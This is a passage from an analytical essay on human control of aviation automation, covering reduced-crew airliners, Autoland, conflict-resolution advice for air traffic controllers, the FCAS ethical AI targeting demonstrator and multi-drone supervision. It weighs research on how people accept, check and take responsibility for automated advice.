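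The savings are also uncertain. According to the final report, the economic benefit would probably be small unless regulators allowed two-pilot crews to work longer duty periods, and an interrupted rest would do the most harm during those longer periods.

EASA has since directed its rulemaking towards "smart cockpit" technology for flights with two pilots. New systems must be shown to be beneficial there before anyone uses them to justify a smaller crew. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reports that the agency had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) attributes the pause to union opposition and expects Airbus to continue its work. EASA itself attributes the pause to the research result. As of late 2026, large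 European airliners still need two pilots.

### Control when nobody aboard can fly

| Question | Autoland | One pilot awake in cruise (proposed) | One pilot with ground support (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the function do? | Choose an airport, land and shut down the engines | Fly the cruise on autopilot; descend automatically after a pressure loss | Keep the aircraft safe after incapacitation and land it |
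| Who can stop it? | A pilot, by disconnecting the autopilot | The flying pilot, then the resting pilot once awake | The pilot if able, or the ground operator while the link works |
| How long do they have? | Many minutes in cruise, seconds near the runway | Possibly 15 seconds after a pressure loss; the sleeper may need 35 minutes to recover fully | Almost none during take-off or landing |
| What can they see? | The cockpit displays; controllers have only radar and the broadcasts | Normal displays, with no colleague to question them | On the ground, only what the link carries |
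| Who answers for the result? | Garmin and the regulator for the design; a conscious pilot for leaving it on | The captain, even for decisions made while asleep | Unsettled between pilot, operator, airline and manufacturer |

If a lone pilot collapses and a passenger presses the Autoland button, no one aboard has control in the ordinary sense. The passenger can start the function but cannot judge what it does. Control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense can still exist, because the aircraft's behavior responds to a reason everyone aboard shares, to land alive, and because people at Garmin and the regulator knowingly chose how it would do so. Those earlier choices are enough here mainly because the alternative is an aircraft with no pilot.

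Emergency landing systems are harder to justify on an airliner, where the airline would be choosing to leave the second seat empty. The system must then be compared with the rested second pilot who sits there now. When the captain is asleep, the ordering of responsibility, authority and ability also breaks down, because the captain is responsible for a diversion that someone else chose and the captain could not have influenced.

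The criteria designers choose in advance can also be too narrow. Autoland selects a safe runway, but a pilot who has had a stroke also needs a hospital. When one A350 crew landed to get a passenger treated, they chose a nearby airport without fully considering its limited medical care. Designers could add hospitals to the criteria, but they would then have to decide, years before anyone falls ill, how much extra flying time or how much shorter a runway to accept for better care. A conscious pilot can make that decision for the particular patient.

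## Software that advises air traffic controllers

Unlike Autoland, which acts for people who cannot fly, advisory software in air traffic control assists a controller who can usually solve the problem unaided. When it predicts that two aircraft will come too close, it proposes an instruction that the controller can accept, change or refuse. Controllers usually have minutes to decide. Researchers have run several experiments on what makes them accept or refuse a proposal.

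### Eight minutes from a crossing

At cruising altitude, two aircraft are in conflict if their predicted paths bring them within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically at the same time. Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, describe a tool that looks for such conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead. They built it for AWARE, a project in SESAR, the European air traffic research programme. AWARE's assistant uses machine learning, but its conflict tool uses conventional algorithms.

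For each conflict, the tool lists the two aircraft, the time to their closest approach, the predicted distance between them, and whether each will be climbing, descending or level. A resolution advisory also specifies which aircraft should manoeuvre and how.

Suppose that aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north at the same altitude, both at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. A is 64 miles from the point where their paths cross and B is 68 miles from it. A will cross half a minute ahead of B, and their closest distance will be:

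4 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.8 nautical miles

The controller can resolve this conflict in several ways by instructing only B. The distances below assume no wind and an immediate change of heading or speed.

| Instruction to B | B passes | Closest distance if B acts now | If B acts 30 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left 5 degrees | Behind A | 6.9 miles | 6.7 miles |
| Slow by 30 knots | Behind A | 5.8 miles | 5.7 miles |
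| Turn right 10 degrees | In front of A | 5.3 miles | 4.8 miles |

The right turn works only if B makes it promptly. To catch such cases, the AWARE tool tests each manoeuvre as if it began immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and counts it as conflict-free only if all three paths are clear. After 30 seconds the proposal expires and the tool recalculates.

### Replays presented as machine advice

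Controllers have rejected several earlier advisory tools, and one suspected reason is that the software solved conflicts differently than they did. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst used the term "strategic conformance" for the match between the software's way of solving conflicts and the controller's. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how they tested the effect of this match without building any conflict-solving software.

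Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, most of them working en-route traffic, first resolved conflicts by hand in 16 short simulations. The researchers had made these from four basic scenarios, rotating the map and renaming the waypoints to hide the repetition. About three weeks later, the controllers worked through the scenarios again with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its proposals were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but workable ones. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal.

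Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. They also answered faster when the solution was their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9 for a colleague's. Afterwards, they said they had not recognised the replays.

Heavier traffic had almost the same effect on acceptance, raising it from 57.0 to 74.6 per cent. Westin suggests that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, a high acceptance rate can reflect time pressure as well as good advice.

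### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions (23.8 per cent, according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up project). They rejected about 43 per cent of their colleagues' solutions, so a mismatch in strategy can explain only some 18 percentage points of that rate. Something else led controllers to reject advice that matched their own earlier solutions.

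Controllers may reject automated advice because they are prejudiced against machines. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) tested this in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* by giving five experienced Swedish controllers advice labelled as coming from either a colleague or automation. The controllers rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and more like their own, but they accepted 19 of the 20 proposals, so the test could not show whether the label affected their decisions. Some admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with.

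Inconsistency is a better-supported explanation. In the same study, 14 controllers and trainees each solved one right-angle conflict four times. Seven sent the aircraft they were controlling behind the other at least three times, four sent it in front at least three times, and three did each twice. They varied more in details such as which aircraft to turn and in which direction. A controller may therefore have a stable preference for passing behind but not for turning aircraft B left by exactly 5 degrees, and software that copies one past solution may copy a detail the controller never cared about.

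A controller who rejects their own earlier solution is not necessarily making a mistake, because a conflict can have several safe solutions and the controller may have since learned a better one. Such rejections mean that a refusal is poor evidence that the advice was wrong, and that past behaviour is an imperfect guide to what a controller wants now.

### One answer or several

For aircraft A and B, the simplest interface displays "Turn B left 5 degrees" with buttons to accept or reject. It is quick to use, but the controller has to work out the alternatives from memory or the radar picture. Accepting is also the easiest response, which may explain why 19 of the 20 suggestions were accepted.

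*Fault management in supervisory control* describes an experiment in which thirty students on maritime courses diagnosed faults with one of two support tools that gave the same advice. One tool supplied the correct action directly, while the other required the student to enter the symptoms first. Students with the direct tool took more incorrect actions. The result suggests that people use advice better when they have worked on the problem themselves, although students are not experienced controllers, and a controller with eight conflicts on the screen has little time to enter data.

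A list of options leaves more of the choice to the controller. In its CORA project, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol planned to rank candidate solutions based on how groups of controllers had resolved similar conflicts. For A and B, a list ordered by the smallest turn would put the left turn above the right. If B's next waypoint lay to the right, ordering by the shortest route might reverse them. Because the order reflects a judgment about what matters, the controller needs to know who made that judgment.

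SESAR has tested related tools called "What-if" and "What-else", which let controllers examine possible instructions before issuing one. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* reports better situational awareness and larger separation margins, with What-else especially important in dense traffic. But the trials combined these tools with conflict detection and other aids, so they do not show whether offering several options caused the gains or whether ranking the options helps.

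### What an explanation changes

An explanation might add that the left turn takes B 6.9 miles behind A. A controller who prefers 10 miles can now see the difference and turn B further. MAHALO, another SESAR project, tested this kind of explanation with advice from machine-learning models. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, analysed the responses of 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

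Each controller received three kinds of advice: personal, typical of the group, and optimised without regard to controllers' habits. The researchers presented each kind in three ways. The simplest was a line showing the proposed heading. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third also added text giving the intended distance between the aircraft.

More explanation did not generally increase acceptance or agreement, which tended to fall slightly. Controllers' usual margins help explain why. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimised one typically left the distance unchanged, while those with different margins typically altered it by about 2.6 miles. The explanation seems to have helped the second group see that they disagreed with the software, which is better for human control than automatic acceptance.

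The effect of personal advice was also mixed. In one scenario, Swedish controllers preferred personal to optimised advice, but in another scenario, Italian controllers agreed more with the optimised advice. The personal advice may not have been very personal, because there was too little data to train a reliable model for each controller. The researchers instead assembled the personal models from patterns in six solutions per conflict. The optimised models also differed between the countries, with a target separation between aircraft of about 7 miles in Italy and over 10 in Sweden.

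Explanations also have drawbacks. In a 2015 study, Westin and colleagues gave nine trainees either a basic diagram or a fuller one. The trainees found the fuller diagram more cluttered, although they thought it reduced their workload. They took a median of 13.3 seconds to respond to advice based on a colleague's solution with the fuller diagram, compared with 10.2 seconds with the basic one. MAHALO found no effect of explanation on workload ratings. The more serious danger is that a convincing explanation can hide an error. Westin and colleagues mention this danger, citing earlier research, but did not test for it.

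The text in MAHALO stated the software's goal, but not why 7 miles was better than 10. Controllers may also need different explanations at different times. Pérez-Castán and colleagues cite research suggesting that controllers want reasons when they document a decision or need to tell similar conflicts apart. A full justification for every routine turn would mostly take up their time.

### A display of the safe headings

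An ecological interface shows people the limits of a task so they can work out their own solutions. The diagram in these experiments shows a ring around the selected aircraft and colours the headings that would lead to a conflict. For B at its current speed, the coloured part would run from about 3 degrees left to 10 degrees right. The controller can choose any heading outside it, or change the speed and see how the coloured part moves. When the software also proposes a turn, the controller can check it against the ring.

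All the Shannon controllers used this diagram, including when they worked by hand. Controllers seldom use speed changes at cruising altitude, but several said the diagram made them a practical option. Several felt "driven" by it, however, and cut short their own assessment of conflicts when they were busy. In the 2015 study, the fuller diagram displayed the safe combinations of heading and speed. Trainees found it easier to understand but did not accept more of the advice. Both versions were ecological interfaces, so the study cannot show how either compares with an ordinary radar screen.

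A line between safe and unsafe headings can also give false confidence. The 10-degree right turn for B lies just outside the coloured part, but it stops being safe if the pilot is slow to respond. Klomp, Borst and Mulder (2014), in *Ecological interface design*, were concerned that displaying the available control space could make it harder to cope with such variation. They developed a measure of how well a solution withstands disturbances, which a display could use to favour the left turn. A dangerous heading can also appear safe if B's display uses an outdated position for A, because the coloured part is then in the wrong place.

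For A and B, a sensible interface would draw one proposal on the ring, show the predicted distance beside it, and give the reasons on request. The controller could then check a routine proposal at a glance and still find an alternative without starting again. The experiments make this a reasonable choice, but none compared all four interfaces on the same conflict.

### When the controller does nothing

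In the Shannon experiment, half of the proposals took effect only if the controller accepted them, and the other half took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller refused. The researchers found no difference between the two, because controllers nearly always answered in time. The experiment therefore cannot show how the default affects an overloaded controller, who may not answer in time. The default mattered a great deal in Patriot, whose semi-automatic and automatic modes differed in the same way.

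AWARE has two comparable modes:

| Question | Advisory mode | Execution mode |
|---|---|---|
| What may the function do? | Detect conflicts and propose instructions | Also carry out the instruction |
| Who can stop it? | The controller, by not issuing the instruction | The controller, by rejecting the proposal |
| How long do they have? | Up to 15 minutes before the conflict, though each proposal expires after 30 seconds | 30 seconds at first, adjustable for workload |
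| What can they see? | The conflict, the proposal and the reasons for it | The same, plus notice that the software is about to act |
| Who answers for the result? | The controller | Formally the controller |

Pérez-Castán and colleagues write that in execution mode the software acts after informing the controller for a set time, but also that it acts if the controller accepts. A specification would have to settle what happens when the controller doesn't respond. If no response counts as acceptance, the controller remains responsible for an instruction that nobody may have checked. The researchers say that both modes need further assessment before anyone can judge whether they are feasible.

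CODA, a SESAR project that ran from 2023 to February 2026, goes further by letting software change the division of work. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes its aim as anticipating problems and allocating tasks dynamically between controllers and machines. The technology is at an early stage of development. Moving tasks away from a busy controller could preserve time for difficult decisions, but only if the controller always knows which tasks have moved.

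### Does familiar advice strengthen control?

There is a good case for advice that follows a controller's preferences. Conflicts often have no single best solution, so a controller who prefers to send one aircraft behind another has a legitimate reason to want advice that does this. Advice that respects this reason comes closer to satisfying the tracking condition. Controllers can also check it faster, and the second saved in the Shannon experiment could matter when many aircraft need attention.

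But the experiments measured acceptance far more than control. Controllers in the Shannon and 2015 studies knew that every proposal would resolve the conflict, so accepting one was never dangerous. A test of control would include faulty proposals. Suppose one controller accepts 95 per cent of sound advice and 90 per cent of faulty advice, while another accepts 75 per cent of sound advice and 10 per cent of faulty advice. The first has a higher acceptance rate but less control over the outcome. Westin recognises the ethical problem that personalised advice can increase trust without improving the system's performance.

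A controller's habits can be wrong, and software that reproduces them offers no independent check. A colleague taking over the sector may also find highly personal solutions harder to follow. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* labels software that conforms to the controller and explains itself "Perfect AI" and describes it as "doing the right thing", so MAHALO's classification makes these problems easy to overlook.

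According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, eight controllers in the SESAR project JARVIS worked with advice learned from real controllers' decisions, advice based on expert judgment, or conflict detection alone. Comparing learned advice with detection alone can help show whether the advice improves controllers' decisions.

In 2015, Westin and colleagues suggested introducing software with familiar advice and gradually moving it towards better solutions as trust grows. This could help controllers learn, but if nobody tells them about the change, they will be relying on trust they formed when the software behaved differently. An adjustable separation margin, which the MAHALO researchers propose exploring, is easier to defend. A controller could set it to 8 miles, and colleagues and investigators could see that setting. Even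 if a controller habitually turns aircraft like B to the right, the software should still warn them when that turn will not work if the pilot takes 30 seconds to begin it.

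## The Future Combat Air System and its ethics demonstrator

Airbus commissioned a simulator to explore the use of software that proposes military targets in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which France, Germany and Spain planned as a crewed fighter flying with uncrewed aircraft. A person using such software has far less time to find an alternative than an air traffic controller usually has after refusing a proposed turn, and accepting a wrong proposal can kill people. The simulator uses machine learning to recognise vehicles and is meant to help turn ethical and legal principles into engineering requirements.

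### A combat system without its fighter

France and Germany launched FCAS in 2017 to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter from about 2040, according to Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026). Spain joined two years later. Besides the fighter, the plan included "remote carriers", uncrewed aircraft that would scout and fight alongside it, and a "combat cloud", a network that would let all the aircraft share and process data.

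Dassault Aviation was to lead work on the fighter, and Airbus on the remote carriers and the combat cloud. The companies fell out over control of the programme and intellectual property. France, unlike Germany, also needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier. The joint fighter project ended in June 2026. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* reports that cooperation on other elements, including the combat cloud, will continue.

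Germany expects to decide on its next fighter project by the end of March 2027. It may join the programme of Britain, Italy and Japan or back an Airbus-led project for the early 2040s, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation*. France is developing its own fighter. Spain is waiting for Germany's decision, according to Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace con su caza de sexta generación* (2026).

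Much of the AI would run in the cloud and on the uncrewed aircraft, so the ethics work still matters even without a joint fighter. But it is now unclear which programme's engineers would have to follow the resulting requirements.

### The expert panel

In 2019 Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute for communication, information processing and ergonomics, set up an expert panel called the FCAS Forum. Its members, listed in FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, include engineers, a German diplomat, security researchers, a theologian and a writer. At their first two meetings they chose to work openly and to concentrate on engineering, standards and certification, according to Koch and Grohs, in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*. (Wolfgang Koch is FKIE's chief scientist, and Thomas Grohs was Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS.)

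The panel calls its approach "ethics by design". Engineers normally receive operational and technical requirements, such as an aircraft's range. Under this approach, they would also receive requirements based on law, ethics and the rules of engagement, the orders that define when and how a force may use its weapons. The panel has considered using IEEE 7000, a civil standard, to derive these requirements, but participants at its 2022 meeting thought the standard might not fully apply.

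The panel is advisory and cannot bind Dassault or the three governments. Its members were also largely German. According to minutes from October 2021, published by the FCAS Forum (2021), the panel welcomed its first Spanish participant, and France had its own procedures for these questions.

### Eight uses of AI, only one assessed

Nine Airbus engineers identified the main places where FCAS might use AI. Azzano, Boria and colleagues, in *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, describe eight:

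| Use case | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Mission planning and execution | Plan a mission and revise the plan during flight |
| Target detection, recognition and identification | Find and identify possible targets |
| Situational awareness | Combine data into a shared tactical picture |
| Flight guidance, navigation and control | Control the flight of swarms |
| Threat assessment and aiming analysis | Analyse threats and help aim weapons |
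| Cyber security and resilience | Detect anomalies and hostile activity in networks |
| Operator training | Support the training of operators |
| Reduced life-cycle cost | Analyse production, maintenance and logistics data |

The engineers considered the last three to raise relatively few ethical concerns. But they rejected a strict division between acceptable and unacceptable uses because the functions depend on one another. For example, if the recognition software misidentifies a lorry as a missile launcher, the error can enter the tactical picture and then change the mission plan.

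They turned next to the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, written by an expert group appointed by the European Commission. Its initial version had 131 questions under seven headings. One of them, reproduced in FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), is whether developers continuously survey users to check that they understand the system's decisions.

Azzano and colleagues applied the list to only one of the eight cases, target recognition, and used only the headings on transparency and accountability. They found about 90 per cent of the questions under those headings fully applicable. That figure measures the questions' relevance, and a design could still fail all of them. Human oversight, the heading closest to meaningful human control, was among the five they left for later.

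At the panel's April 2021 meeting, a participant objected that the list was generic enough to suit Facebook just as well, and that nobody could derive ethics by design from it. The suggested remedy was to examine individual use cases in detail with pilots and other operators (FCAS Forum, *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting*, 2021).

The engineers' list of open problems is more useful for this purpose. They worried about biased algorithms, about enemies fooling the algorithms by fairly traditional means, and about AI whose reasoning nobody could follow. Faster decisions might escalate a conflict, because each side would see its opportunity to act shrinking. Political leaders might also defer too much to AI-generated analyses.

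Control of the uncrewed aircraft was still undefined. Engineers cannot finish the software until someone decides how an armed carrier may release a weapon, what it does if it loses its data link, how it returns with weapons aboard, and whether it may attack a target that appears unexpectedly.

### Searching for a missile launcher

Airbus contracted FKIE and the company DMI Solutions to build a demonstrator of explainable AI, which gives its user some of the reasons for its output. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, former fighter pilots would help. The demonstrator focuses on the early part of the targeting cycle, whose six stages are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

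The user is looking for the SA-22, a Russian air defence vehicle with 12 missiles and two double-barrelled cannons. It can launch a missile four to six seconds after acquiring a target. Its crew can hide the weapons under a tarpaulin, and it resembles many civilian and friendly military trucks.

The FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021) sets the search around the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis, where the attacking force wants to destroy a power relay station. An uncrewed aircraft circles ahead of the main force, and the user sees simulated video from its camera. Two SA-22 batteries already protect the station. Some of their vehicles move, two more batteries arrive, and two military convoys pass through the area. The user must assess as many vehicles as possible before the enemy detects and shoots down the aircraft.

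The work is divided as follows:

1. The software detects vehicles in the video and gives each a label and a percentage. In the October 2021 mock-up, four vehicles had scores of 62, 65, 70 and 83 per cent.
2. The user opens the details of a vehicle. For the one labelled "SA22 (83%)", the mock-up marks a radar and a cannon and has entries for the rules of engagement and for signals intelligence (intercepted radio and radar emissions).
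3. The user confirms or rejects the target, or asks for more information.

In *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, Koch (2022) adds that the user should be able to see which sensor "tipped the scales" and how confident the software is in each. The software would also check the rules of engagement where fixed algorithms can do so. The user plays the operator of the carrier's sensors and does not also have to fly an aircraft.

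### From a user's objection to a requirement

The panel wanted feedback from the demonstrator that engineers could turn into technical requirements and that could also inform the ethical and legal debate. Koch planned for users to search for vehicles with and without AI, so that developers could compare the two.

At the April 2021 meeting, participants discussed a decision time of 30 seconds. One called this very unrealistic in an aircraft, where people usually have three to five seconds. The response was that the system should collect and process information earlier, so that the operator has both the facts and enough time to use them. An engineer could turn this into a testable requirement by specifying how many seconds before the last useful moment the information must appear.

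This came from a meeting, however, not a trial. Koch's paper, the panel's minutes from 2021 and 2022, and the slides by Koch and Grohs contain no user results and give no participant numbers, error rates or decision times. The German Air Force's view that recognising the target in this scenario would be "hopeless" without AI was a judgment rather than a measurement.

The slides, prepared for a March 2023 meeting, mention a second version of the simulator and a proposal to collect air force feedback in a prototyping laboratory. A question mark follows "value elicitation process", so the method for turning users' experience into requirements seems to have been undecided.

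### What 83 per cent means

Participants in the October 2021 meeting had trouble with the percentages. Some people consider 80 per cent high and others low. One participant said that rules of engagement would never set a figure at which a soldier may confirm a target, and that the person who acts is legally responsible.

Even accurate percentages are easy to misjudge. If 83 of every 100 vehicles labelled "83 per cent" really are SA-22s, and the other scores are equally reliable, the expected number of SA-22s among the four in the mock-up is:

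0.62 + 0.65 + 0.70 + 0.83 = 2.8

A user who confirmed all four would therefore make 1.2 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the probability that all four labels are correct is:

0.62 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.83 ≈ 0.23

The percentages can also become inaccurate when the surroundings change. Suppose, using invented rates, that the software flags 90 per cent of SA-22s and 5 per cent of other heavy trucks. In a test with ten of each, it flags nine SA-22s and, on average, half a truck, so about 95 per cent of its flags are correct. On a motorway with ten SA-22s and 200 other trucks, it flags nine SA-22s and ten trucks, so only 47 per cent are correct. A user trained on the test would trust the software far too much on the motorway.

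Koch notes that military reporting procedures assign probability ranges to words, and that "likely" covers 30 to 90 per cent. All four vehicles in the mock-up are "likely" on that scale. He considers a rule that would block automatic attacks below a set probability, but cautions that it might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable.

### Koch's case for engineering

Koch argues that only people can be responsible, so no machine can act responsibly or irresponsibly. A machine's design can still make it easier or harder for people to act well. Without automation, commanders in fast air combat with many sensors could not form an adequate picture of the situation, and would be formally in charge of decisions they could not properly make.

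Koch therefore wants software that assembles a picture of the situation and carries out commanders' decisions, along with functions that test whether the picture is reliable and whether an action complies with the rules. The software should check for its own blind spots, for detected objects that do not exist, and for signs of enemy interference. People must retain superior information and real options.

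Koch also thinks some legal rules can be written into software. A zone where the system may not attack is fairly simple to encode, but proportionality is harder because it requires weighing harm to civilians against military advantage. An early assistant would check the simple rules and leave the complex ones to a person, though Koch expects it might take over more of them as trust grows.

Koch thinks that asking whether a human is in or on the loop is too narrow a test. He believes that fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft may sometimes be justified, provided a distinct "somebody" is always responsible. His condition is close to tracing, but making someone responsible does not give them the understanding that tracing requires.

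His comparison with unaided commanders is the strongest part of the case. A participant with an operator's view pointed out in 2021 that people choosing targets in fog or under stress also rely on probabilities. But the comparison supports the AI only if people make better decisions with it. Trials would have to show this, and any that have been run are unpublished.

### Control at the last button

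Critics reply that designers make most of the important choices before the user sees a "Confirm" button. Designers select the training data, decide which vehicles to highlight and set the threshold for doing so. If that threshold is 60 per cent, the system will not highlight a tarpaulin-covered launcher that scores 45 per cent, and a busy user may never look at it. Koch acknowledges part of this problem. At the time of his paper, only the AI designated targets in the demonstrator, which he thought "could be seen critical, even unethical".

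An explanation can leave out just as much. A box marked "cannon" shows the user which part of the image the software has labeled, but not why it classified the shape as a cannon rather than equipment on a construction vehicle. If the screen shows that the software has checked the rules of engagement, a user may assume it has checked proportionality when it has checked only the location.

Checking also takes time. Spending 15 seconds on each of twenty vehicles takes five minutes, compared with one minute for three-second glances. Users who investigate every vehicle lose much of the speed that justified the AI, but if they skip the checks they are simply trusting it. Some critics go too far in concluding that meaningful control is impossible at such speeds, because a user could confirm the clear cases quickly and spend the time on the doubtful ones. This would work only if the display helps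 people recognise which cases are doubtful, and a wrong label shown with high confidence makes that harder.

The panel's discussion gives some reason for concern. According to the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022), Patriot's 30 years of automation had raised no significant issues because people performed the critical functions. But Patriot crews were performing those functions in 2003 when they shot down two friendly aircraft.

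### What the simulator can test

| Question | In the demonstrator | Open for a real system |
|---|---|---|
| What may the function do? | Detect, track and label vehicles | Whether it may also start an attack |
| Who can stop it? | The user, by rejecting a target | Who controls an armed carrier after its link fails |
| How long do they have? | Until the enemy shoots down the aircraft | Possibly three to five seconds for a pilot |
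| What can they see? | Video, labels, percentages and some grounds for them | Possible targets below the threshold and rules the software cannot check |
| Who answers for the result? | The person who confirms, on the panel's reading of the law | How responsibility is shared with the manufacturer |

Simulated video cannot show how well the software would recognise real vehicles or resist real deception. The scenario also has one operator and one uncrewed aircraft, while FCAS would combine many sensors and users. The scenario's AI only classifies vehicles and does not judge whether a person on the ground is taking part in the fighting, which participants considered harder.

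The simulator is better suited to testing the interface. Researchers could show pilots 40 labelled vehicles, ten of them mislabelled, and count how many wrong labels the pilots confirm and how many correct ones they reject. They could repeat this with and without explanations, allowing five seconds per vehicle and then 30. If pilots confirm as many wrong labels with explanations as without, the explanations have not improved their control, even if the pilots like them.

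## One operator supervising several aircraft

In the FCAS simulator, one user watches one uncrewed aircraft, but armed forces and delivery companies want one person to supervise several. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that carry sensors and missiles and that a fighter pilot commands. Civil operators want remote staff to oversee fleets of drones. Nobody can steer several aircraft by hand at once, so the aircraft must fly themselves most of the time and need human input only occasionally.

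### A fighter pilot and one drone

In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A Fury, a CCA built by Anduril. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force describing the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who sent high-level directives to the aircraft. Software on the Fury turned the directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Fighters had flown beside CCAs during the summer without controlling them. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or any details of the software, so it is unclear how much of the software uses machine learning.

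Tests with the MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that General Atomics uses as a stand-in, give a better idea of the commands. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an F-22 pilot had an MQ-20 perform tactical manoeuvres, change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and engage simulated threats. In an earlier test, the pilot used a tablet. A General Atomics vice president said it is very hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. For the February flight, engineers replaced the tablet with software on the F-22 and a different pilot interface.

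On 26 October, several CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, using software from Shield AI. The company did not give the number or type of aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. CCAs have also fired live missiles at digital targets: the Fury in July and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance in November, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). Air Force Materiel Command said that the July test emphasised "the retention of human oversight for weapon release". Oversight could mean that a person must approve each shot, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, or only that a person can stop one, as in its automatic mode.

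The only ratio the Air Force has confirmed for a fighter pilot is therefore one to one. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a flight with the same ratio, in which a ground operator sent mission-level commands to a YFQ-42A for more than four hours. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and 1,000 in all, but none of these flights shows how many CCAs a pilot can direct while flying a fighter.

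In an exercise described in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, operational airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled every YFQ-44A sortie. Their experience should be a better guide to everyday use than that of test pilots, who were the first to judge Auto GCAS. The Air Force has not published data on the airmen's workload or errors.

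### Remote staff and civil fleets

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, explains that US rules for small drones bar one person from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one drone at a time without a waiver. Delivery companies such as Zipline work under individual FAA approvals, so civil operations have no single ratio of drones to operators. At these companies, software steers each drone along a planned route, while staff watch for exceptions and can order a drone to wait, turn back or land.

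In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. It would cover operations, manufacturing, separation distances, security and record-keeping, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. A few days before that deadline, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the rule was still under White House review, where it had been since July. Until a final rule takes effect, operators still need individual permission.

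AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reported that more than half of the public comments concerned right of way. In some airspace, the proposed rule would require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically to give way to a drone. The reason is practical, since remote staff cannot look out of a window and software can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position. But the pilot of an old aircraft without a transmitter can hardly give way to a small drone that is almost impossible to see. The pilot and the drone's supervisor may both be unaware of the other aircraft, so a right-of-way rule alone cannot keep the two apart.

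Air traffic control still works largely by voice, which also makes it difficult for one pilot to supervise several larger drones in airspace shared with airliners. An industry speaker quoted by Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024) pointed out that one pilot cannot easily talk to several controllers at once. If a pilot's four aircraft are in four sectors, two controllers may call at the same time. The speaker concluded that such operations will have to work without routine voice communication.

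### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can effectively control. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood proposed estimating it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long an aircraft can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level, including the time to understand the problem, choose a solution and send the command.

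Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, derive the formula from a timeline. An operator with one aircraft attends to it for the interaction time, ignores it for the neglect time, and then starts again. The neglect time is free, so the operator can fill it with interactions with other aircraft. The number that fit is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and adding the original aircraft gives:

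aircraft per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each aircraft can manage alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the result is:

120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 aircraft

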